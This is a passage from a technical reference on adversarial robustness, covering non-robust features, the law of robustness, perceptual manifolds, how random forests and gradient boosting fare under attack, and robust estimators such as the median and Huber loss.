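A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading, as with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' proof. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

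A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The larger feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The smaller one alone gives 97.7% because it varies so little within each class. If the two vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives the smaller feature 40 times as much weight and is right 98.7% of the time.

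An attacker who shifts the smaller feature by 0.2 reduces this accuracy to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the larger feature would still have 78.8% accuracy after a shift of 0.2. This shift is small by the attacker's measure but very large compared with how much the smaller feature usually varies. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for normally distributed data, fragility comes from the mismatch between these two ways of measuring distance.

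### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building training sets whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a different target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". For CIFAR-10, they limited each alteration to a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

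They trained a new network on these images from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In one version they chose each target at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
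| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more striking, because a network that learned the visible shapes would get almost every test image wrong. It must have learned something from the small alterations that also predicts the class of ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to medical images and reports useful non-robust features there too.

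This explanation also accounts for transfer. If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, an alteration that reverses a pattern should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 to make the images with fixed targets, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The experiment with random targets is weaker evidence for non-robust features than the one with fixed targets. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can also add faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, even a faint trace helps to predict them because the image's visible content is unrelated to the label. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the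 random version, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed version.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) found that a network can also learn to classify correctly from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong. Wallace argues that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the two experiments are similar but say that this supports their view. The errors contain information because the first model learned real patterns. If it calls a horse on green grass a frog, a new network trained on that wrong label still learns that frogs often appear with green.

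### Attacks that teach a network nothing

Other adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack to push an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping the answers of ten other networks correct. At the 8/255 limit, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

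Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on the new ones. The second network had learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. The new examples exploit peculiarities of one trained network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never meant that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They claim that the fragile patterns would remain even if the bugs were fixed.

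To measure how often standard attacks rely on each weakness, Crawford and colleagues attacked one ResNet-50 and checked whether the alterations also affected four copies trained from different random starts. If an attack hardly changed the copies' predictions, they counted it as a bug. Bugs made up 39.6% of the successful attacks at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are often easier to reach with a very small change, but at the usual limit standard attacks almost always reverse patterns that the copies share.

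Bugs are also less stable. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network still assigned 95.1% of standard adversarial examples to the target class, but it classified 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method correctly again.

Adversarial training protects against both fragile shared patterns and bugs. It raised the average change needed to manipulate the patterns from about 3 steps per colour value to about 13. Another method, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, mainly reduced the number of bugs and left the patterns as fragile as before.

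### Are these patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns should be called useful. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one that kept mainly the robust features of a trained network and one that kept mainly the non-robust features, and trained networks on each with four methods. One method was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and use labels only to train a simple classifier on top.

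Li and colleagues divided each result by the same method's accuracy on the original images. The worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well with ordinary training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

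This weakens the claim that every good model of photographs would find the same patterns. It does not change the explanation for ordinary classifiers, because the patterns do help them classify new photographs correctly, even if the same patterns are useless for filling in missing parts of an image.

The dispute also concerns the robust version of the data that Ilyas and colleagues made. For each original image, they took a randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's internal features for the two matched. A network trained on the changed images in the ordinary way was somewhat robust, which they took as evidence that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

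That robustness is limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that had supplied the features. Li and colleagues take such results as a sign that fragile features in the data are not the only weakness. Crawford and colleagues, however, found that the network had relearned fragile patterns from the supposedly robust images. This could happen if robust and fragile features are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small, meaningless-looking details that are closely linked to recognisable ones.

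Fragile patterns do not prove that a robust model must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A network can also be fragile because it has too few parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit noisy training data very closely. They proved that such a model can change only gradually if it has many more parameters than it needs just to fit the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their law is

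$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant described earlier, $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of inputs per example and $p$ is the number of parameters. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the part of the variation in the labels that cannot be predicted from the inputs, and $\tau$ is how far the model's average squared training error is below $\sigma^2$.

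The law rests on three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional bell-shaped data have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such groups.
- The labels contain some noise.

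The proof compares how unlikely a good fit is with how many functions the model can represent. Isoperimetry makes the output of any single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ nearly constant, so a function chosen before seeing the data has little chance of matching random labels of both classes. The probability that it matches all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the square root in the law.

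For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. The square root is 1 for a model with that many parameters, about 10 for a model with 1.5 million, and about 55 for a model with 50,000, or one parameter per image. These figures are useful for comparing models but are not actual Lipschitz constants, because the law leaves out unknown constants.

About $nd$ parameters are also enough for a smooth fit when the training examples are well separated. A model can store every training example and its label, then add a smooth bump of the right height around each example. This takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, or 153.65 million in this case. The construction shows that a smooth fit exists, but nothing guarantees that training will find it or that it will classify new images well.

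Nobody knows how closely photographs satisfy the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound, proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any distribution of inputs. Under that bound, about 50,000 parameters might be enough for the same images. The original law also concerns squared error and Euclidean distance, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends such laws to common classification losses. A Lipschitz constant measures the function's steepest slope, which may occur far from any photograph.

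Bubeck and Sellke give rough estimates for real data, which they call highly speculative. They assume that images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. For handwritten digits, this gives a minimum of 1 million to 10 million parameters, somewhat more than the 200,000 to 3 million at which networks became robust in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. For ImageNet, it gives 10 billion to 100 billion, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

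### Is complexity to blame?

Millions of parameters let a neural network draw very complicated boundaries, but the law of robustness implies that shrinking the network can make it more fragile. A model with too few parameters can fit noisy data only by changing steeply somewhere. The experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since very small digit networks could not learn to be both accurate and robust, and larger networks gained more from adversarial training. The linear classifier for threes and sevens was also fragile, despite being simple.

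Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth function. The law gives only the minimum number needed, and nothing in ordinary training favors a smooth function over a steep one that fits equally well. The law also does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

An experiment by Nakkiran shows that a network with a fixed number of parameters can be robust or fragile, depending on how closely it fits wrong labels. The network was trained to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

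Complexity is associated with fragility when it means steepness, or how rapidly a function's output changes with its input. Yang and colleagues found much larger local changes in an ordinary network than in adversarially trained ones. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to steepness, so parameter count alone cannot explain fragility.

### Classes that cover too much of the input space

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. This set includes images that no camera would produce. If the set for "cat" fills nearly all of the input space, then almost any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

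To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change its colour values in the direction that makes the class more likely, until the probability passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the resulting images occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is only about 1.5.

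Their other measure compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions rises. It gives only a lower bound for the networks, because a reliable estimate would take far too many samples. These are the averages for CIFAR-10 classes:

| Images in one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
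| Images accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network is the WideResNet-28-10 from the start of this reference, and its 3,060 dimensions are almost all of the 3,072 possible. On ImageNet, the images an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs had about 20. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. The images it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom" had about as many dimensions as those it accepted for a string of random letters.

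Salvatore and colleagues use a simple geometric model to relate a class's dimension to its distance from a random point. They treat the class as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The part of the squared distance that lies outside the ellipsoid's own dimensions averages $(D-d)/6$. When $D$ is 3,072, this is about 509 for a 20-dimensional class but only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In their simulations, the full squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rose to $D$.

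The simulation reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, while an attacker who changes every colour value by 8 steps moves the image a distance of only 1.74. The number of dimensions alone therefore does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

To test their idea on real classifiers, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions, and random starting images were further from these sets. For the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some generated images looked like horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the fewest dimensions, between 80 and 140. Images from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy looked like noise.

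This gives their account an advantage over explanations that depend only on the number of inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that, for one artificial dataset, a given error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. But all 18 networks receive the same 3,072 inputs and still differ greatly in robustness. They also differ in the size of the sets that they accept, and training can change that size.

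### Cause or restatement?

It is less clear that the large sets cause fragility. Saying that almost every image lies close to the set of images the network labels "cat" is nearly the same as saying that a small change can make the network label almost any image "cat". Dimension and robustness could therefore be correlated because they measure the same property.

The sampling method makes this more likely. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A fragile network needs only a small change to reach 90%, so the finished images are still mostly noise and have nearly as many dimensions. A robust network requires larger changes, which make common patterns more likely to appear. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs and found similar differences between networks. This supports their distance results, but does not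 remove the effect that starting from noise has on the estimated dimensions.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, while the network's figures cover every kind of image it would accept. People would still recognise a cat if each colour value changed slightly, so the set of images they call cats extends at least a little in all 3,072 directions. Its participation ratio might still be low, but nobody has sampled that set in the way the network's set was sampled.

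The results still show that ordinary networks confidently classify huge numbers of images that mean nothing to people, and that adversarial training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile patterns cannot fully explain why robust networks' sets shrink as a whole. But adversarial training could produce both the smaller sets and the robustness. A stronger test would be to reduce the sets' number of dimensions directly, without training on attacked images, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

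## How forests and boosting combine trees, and what voting protects against

A random forest averages many decision trees that each predict the answer, while gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Averaging reduces mistakes that differ from tree to tree, but it does little against an attacker who finds a single change to the input that makes most of the trees wrong. Giving the trees different features can force the attacker to change more of the input.

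### Building a decision tree

The algorithm that builds a tree starts with all the training examples in one group. It tries every feature and every useful threshold, keeps the test that best separates the examples, and then repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. When the tree has to predict a number, a common score for a split is

$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,\big(\bar y_L-\bar y_R\big)^2$$

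where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples on the two sides and $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$ are their average answers. The score equals the drop in total squared error that the split achieves.

Suppose four flats have floor areas of 30, 40, 60 and 80 square metres and monthly rents of \$1,000, \$1,200, \$2,000 and \$2,600. The possible thresholds are 35, 50 and 70. With rents in hundreds of dollars, these thresholds have scores of 65, 144 and 108, so the algorithm splits at 50. If it stops there, the tree predicts \$1,100 for every flat below 50 square metres and \$2,300 for every larger one.

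The output is constant on each side of the split because the end of each branch stores a single number, the average rent of the training flats that reached it. (A classification tree stores the most common class or the share of each class.) Enlarging a flat from 41 to 49 square metres doesn't change its predicted rent, but enlarging it from 49.9 to 50.1 raises the prediction by \$1,200. With more features and splits, the regions become boxes, each with its own constant output.

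Trees are also sensitive to their training data. If the third flat's rent were \$1,600, the best first split would move from 50 to 70, and every later split would start from different groups.

### Random forests

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, used this instability. Bagging trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the training set and has the same number of examples. Some examples appear several times, and about a third don't appear at all. The trees then vote, or average their outputs if they predict numbers. On 11 datasets, bagging reduced the share of misclassified test examples by 6% to 77%.

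Bagging only helps if the models it combines differ. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, changes little from one bootstrap sample to the next, so averaging has little effect. Bagging can make a model less sensitive to changes in its training data, but not necessarily to changes in its inputs.

A random forest makes the trees differ more. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gives this procedure:

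1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training data.
2. Grow a full-sized tree on it. At each split, pick a few features at random and search only those for the best threshold.
3. Repeat this for 100 or more trees, and let them vote or average their outputs.

Without the random choice of features, a very informative feature would appear near the top of almost every tree. On a dataset of printed letters, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 19.8% of new examples on average, while the whole forest misclassified 3.5%.

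The chapter *Random Forests* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) explains the gain with a formula. Suppose each of $B$ trees has a prediction with variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictions of any two trees have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average combines $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, all divided by $B^2$, which gives

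$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

For 100 trees with a correlation of 0.3, this is $0.3\sigma^2+0.007\sigma^2=0.307\sigma^2$. If the trees were independent, it would be $0.01\sigma^2$. So the 100 correlated trees are about as good as three independent ones, and adding a million more would still leave $0.3\sigma^2$. Correlations in real forests are often lower, and the textbook gives 0.05 or less as typical. With 100 trees, that would leave about $0.06\sigma^2$ or less.

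The correlation between trees depends largely on how many splits they share. According to *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024), the main term in a forest's variance doubles with each additional split that two trees have in common.

Choosing from fewer features can also make splits worse, because the best feature may not be available. In simulations for *When do Random Forests work?*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) found that random feature selection almost always reduced variance but usually increased bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over many training sets. Forests tended to outperform plain bagging when the data were noisy or the features were correlated, while bagging tended to do better when many features were irrelevant.

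### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes the method for any smooth loss, but it is easiest to follow with squared error. The model starts by predicting the average training target for every input. Each round fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds its output, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, to the prediction.

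For the four flats, the starting prediction is \$1,700 and the remaining errors are −700, −500, +300 and +900. The first tree splits at 50 square metres and outputs the average remaining error on each side, −600 and +600. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model adds half of each output to its predictions, which leaves errors of −400, −200, 0 and +600. The best split for these errors is at 70 square metres, so the second tree outputs −200 and +600, and the model again adds half.

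| Floor area | Actual rent | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | \$1,000 | \$1,700 | \$1,400 | \$1,300 |
| 40 | \$1,200 | \$1,700 | \$1,400 | \$1,300 |
| 60 | \$2,000 | \$1,700 | \$2,000 | \$1,900 |
| 80 | \$2,600 | \$1,700 | \$2,000 | \$2,300 |
| Average error | | \$600 | \$300 | \$200 |

The second tree made the prediction for the third flat slightly worse, because it had to give the three smaller flats the same correction. Later trees could repair this.

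For classification, the trees add to a score for each class, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct class a probability of 70%, the remaining error for that class is 0.3, while a wrong class given 20% has a remaining error of −0.2.

Small steps need more trees but usually give better predictions. In one of Friedman's simulations, a learning rate of 1 worked best with 15 trees, and the error was 48% of that from a constant prediction. A rate of 0.125 worked best with 146 trees and reduced the error to 32%. Friedman could not fully explain why small steps helped so much.

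Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe one of the most widely used versions. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, 17 used it. XGBoost first scores a group of examples by

$$S=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

where $G$ is the sum of the loss gradients in the group and $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives. The gain from splitting the group in two is then

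$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\big(S_{\text{left}}+S_{\text{right}}-S_{\text{unsplit}}\big)-\gamma$$ For squared error, $G$ is the sum of the remaining errors with the sign reversed, and $H$ is the number of examples. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are zero, the gain is half the score used for the single tree above.

The constant $\gamma$ penalizes each extra region, and $\lambda$ shrinks the output of regions with few examples. With $\lambda=1$, the first tree in the example would output −400 and +400 instead of −600 and +600. XGBoost can also restrict the features available to each tree, an idea that Chen and Guestrin took from random forests.

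### When a majority vote helps

Suppose 11 classifiers each misclassify 20% of inputs, and a majority decides between two classes. The vote is wrong when at least six of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{11-k}\approx 1.2\%$$

If all 11 classifiers make their mistakes on the same inputs, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single classifier. The vote can also be wrong more often than any single classifier. If exactly six classifiers were wrong whenever any of them was, the vote would be wrong on almost 37% of inputs, although each classifier would still be wrong on only 20%.

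Breiman derived a bound for forests that combines the accuracy of the trees with their correlation:

$$\text{forest error}\le\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

The strength $s$ is the share of trees that vote for the correct class minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong class, averaged over inputs. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ measures how strongly the trees tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. Weak trees can form an accurate forest if their correlation is low enough.

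Breiman tested this on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 features, each carrying very little information. The individual trees in one forest were wrong about 60% of the time, but the forest was wrong only 2.8% of the time, when the lowest possible error was 1.0%. The bound is very loose, since it gives about 76% for this forest.

Voting makes an ensemble more likely than a single member to give the members' most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Breiman pointed out in his 1996 paper on bagging that combining poor classifiers can produce a worse one. If an attacker raises each member's error from 20% to 60% on some set of inputs, a majority vote of 11 members is wrong on about 75% of those inputs, even if the members' errors are still independent.

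### One alteration, many trees

The independence assumption fails under deliberate attack, when protection is most needed. Accidental mistakes, such as those caused by an odd bootstrap sample, tend to differ between trees, so averaging suppresses them. But an attacker looks for a change that causes the same mistake in many trees.

To see exactly what averaging offers, let $m_b(x)$ be member $b$'s score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, so that a positive value means a correct answer. For alterations $\delta$ within the perturbation limit,

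$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}m_b(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \min_{\delta}\ m_b(x+\delta)$$

On the right, the attacker uses the most damaging alteration for each member separately, while on the left the attacker must use one alteration for all of them, as in a real attack. The difference between the two sides is the protection gained by combining the members, and it is zero if the same alteration is the most damaging one for every member.

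*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which voting protects the ensemble. Three trees all classify an input correctly. The input's first feature is 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. The first tree errs if the value falls to 10 or below, the second errs if it rises above 12, and the third has its threshold at 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the vote stays correct. If the second tree also erred at values of 10 or below, a single change would fool both and reverse the vote.

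Trees in an ordinary forest often have similar weaknesses, because they learn from overlapping samples of the same data and search for the same informative features. Breiman grew a forest to identify the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Using just one of those votes gave an error of 4.3%, about the same as using all 16. When Breiman shuffled that vote among the members, the full forest's error tripled. Shuffling gives nearly half the members the wrong value, so the other 15 votes limited the damage, but an attacker would still change that vote first.

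Trees can share weaknesses even when the correlation $\rho$ in the variance formula is low. The textbook stresses that $\rho$ describes how two trees' predictions for a fixed input vary together across random draws of the training data. It does not measure whether the trees react in the same way when the input changes. Suppose the trees in the rent example have thresholds scattered between 45 and 55 square metres. Their predictions for a 50-square-metre flat may then be nearly uncorrelated, but changing a flat's recorded area from 44 to 56 moves every tree's prediction in the same direction.

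The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem also combines weak predictors, which makes it both accurate and fragile. Averaging cancels the independent noise in the weak features, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an attack that shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction.

This does not contradict the 2026 proofs, described earlier, that bagging can produce robust classifiers. In those proofs, each member is chosen because it makes few robust errors on its sample, whereas the algorithm for an ordinary forest chooses splits only by how well they separate unaltered examples.

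### Why boosting lacks the averaging argument

Each boosted tree after the first corrects the trees before it instead of estimating the whole answer, so the variance formula does not describe their sum. In the rent example, the second tree's outputs of −200 and +600 are useful only as corrections to the first tree. If an attacker changes a flat's recorded area from 49 to 51 square metres, the first tree's contribution rises by \$600, but the second tree's output stays the same because it splits at 70. The second tree learned to correct the first tree's errors on the training data, so it does not correct the new error that the attacker causes.

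Breiman suspected that boosting and forests are more alike than this suggests. AdaBoost, an earlier boosting method, gives more weight to training examples that previous trees got wrong. Breiman ran it on breast cancer data, then grew a forest whose trees used AdaBoost's weightings in random order. The forest's error was 2.94%, compared with 2.91% for AdaBoost. The order of the trees may therefore matter little for AdaBoost's clean accuracy, but the experiment did not test attacks or trees fitted to remaining errors.

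The usual explanation for a forest's stability gives no reason to expect boosted trees to be robust, but that doesn't prove they are less robust than forests.

### Giving trees different features

If no two members of an ensemble share a feature, changing one feature can affect only one vote, so an attacker has to alter more features. If 11 such members all classify an input correctly, the attacker must change at least six features to reverse the result.

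Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a guarantee. Ignoring ties, the number of features that an attacker can change without affecting the result is at least

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

With a vote of 9 to 2, $r$ is 3, because three changed votes still leave a majority of 6 to 5. The guarantee holds no matter how much each feature changes, even if the attacker also changed the same features throughout the training data. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. On a table of weather data, it was four features, compared with one.

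The random choice of features in an ordinary forest doesn't provide this protection, because the algorithm chooses again at every split. With 57 features and seven candidates per split, any given feature has a 99.9% chance of being a candidate at least once in a tree with 50 splits. Most trees can therefore use the same few informative features.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, divide the features at random into $2b+1$ groups and train one tree on each. An attacker who changes $b$ features can reach at most $b$ of these trees, which is always a minority. Repeating this with new random groups produces a larger forest with the same property. They compared several forests of about 100 trees on a spam dataset with 57 features, where the attacker could change one or two features by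 any amount:

| How the trees get their features | Clean accuracy | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| A random fifth of the features for each tree | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Three separate groups ($b=1$) | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Nine separate groups ($b=4$) | 88% | 83% | 77% |

Splitting the features into separate groups made the forest much more robust but reduced its clean accuracy, because each tree had less information. Three groups offered little protection against an attacker who could change two features, since those changes could affect two of every three trees. Even when the attacker can't affect most of the trees, the vote is correct only if enough of the unaffected trees are right. The method therefore needs data in which several separate groups of features can each predict the answer fairly well.

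The guarantee also requires that the attacker can change only a few features. The usual limit for photographs allows a small change to every colour value, so the attacker can affect every member of the ensemble at once and the guarantee no longer applies.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues address small changes to many features by controlling the trees' thresholds. The trees may share features, but any two trees' thresholds for the same feature must be more than twice the perturbation limit apart. A permitted change to one feature can then cross a threshold in at most one tree. To fool six of 11 trees, an attacker must alter at least six features, each already close to a suitable threshold. The method removes parts of an ordinary forest until the thresholds are far enough apart, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

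This spacing also makes robustness much easier to check, because an evaluator can find the smallest successful attack on each tree separately and combine the results. But as *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out, the original result assumes that every tree has an equal vote. Boosted trees add scores of different sizes, so an attacker may need to change the output of only a few influential trees.

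## Outliers and wrong labels in training data

Protecting a model against bad training data often reduces its accuracy very little. Extreme feature values barely affect trees, though extreme targets can distort them. Randomly wrong labels harm random forests far less than AdaBoost, but this advantage doesn't hold over every boosting method, and one recent comparison found gradient boosting more robust than a random forest. Neural networks can memorise completely random labels, although they tend to learn the true patterns first.

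### The mean, the median and Huber's loss

The oldest exact version of the trade-off concerns the average of a few numbers. Suppose five similar flats rent for \$1,000, \$1,100, \$1,200, \$1,300 and \$1,400, so the mean and the median are both \$1,200. If someone records the last rent as \$14,000, the mean rises to \$3,720 but the median stays at \$1,200. The median is still \$1,200 if the fourth rent is also misrecorded as \$13,000. If a third error changes \$1,200 to \$12,000, the median becomes \$12,000.

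The breakdown point is the largest share of the data that can take arbitrary values without making the result arbitrarily bad. It is 0% for the mean, because a single value can shift it by any amount, and almost 50% for the median of a large sample.

The median is less precise on clean data, however. An estimator's efficiency is the lowest achievable variance divided by the estimator's own variance. For $n$ values from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean achieves the lowest variance, and

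$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{median})\approx\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \text{efficiency of the median}\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 64\%$$

The median of 100 clean values is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64.

The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, and the median minimises the sum of absolute errors. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, combined the two. For an error $r$ and a threshold $\delta$, Huber's loss is

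$$L(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\big(|r|-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big) & \text{if } |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Each value pulls the estimate towards itself by its distance from the estimate, up to a maximum of $\delta$. With $\delta$ at \$300 and one rent wrongly recorded as \$14,000, the estimate is \$1,225, where the four correct rents pull it down by a total of \$300 and the wrong one pulls it up by \$300. The estimate would be the same if the wrong rent were \$1 million. With the second error, it rises to \$1,300, so it is less stable than the median but still close to the true rents.

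On normal data, a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations gives 95% efficiency. The breakdown point is still 50% if the estimate of the standard deviation also resists outliers. The trade-off is therefore a small loss of precision for a lot of protection against outliers. If the data naturally contain many extreme values, there may be no trade-off, because the robust estimate is also more accurate.

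### Extreme values in a tree

A tree's splits depend only on the order of the feature values. The four flats in the earlier example have areas of 30, 40, 60 and 80 square metres and rents of \$1,000, \$1,200, \$2,000 and \$2,600. If someone records the largest area as 8,000 square metres, it is still the largest, so the tree still splits at 50 and makes the same predictions. The slope of a straight line fitted by least squares would fall from \$33 per square metre to about 15 cents.

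An error that changes the order can still distort the tree's predictions. If the 80 becomes an 8, the best first split moves to 19 square metres, and the tree predicts \$2,600 for the smallest flats.

Extreme targets are more harmful, because each leaf (the end of a branch) stores an average. If the largest flat's rent is wrongly recorded as \$26,000, the best split moves from 50 to 70 square metres, and the tree predicts \$26,000 for every flat above that size. A random forest only reduces this error, because most of its bootstrap samples still contain the wrong rent.

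### Boosting with a robust loss

Gradient boosting with squared error has the same weakness, because each tree fits the remaining errors and one huge error can dominate the fit. Friedman therefore also described versions that use absolute error and Huber loss.

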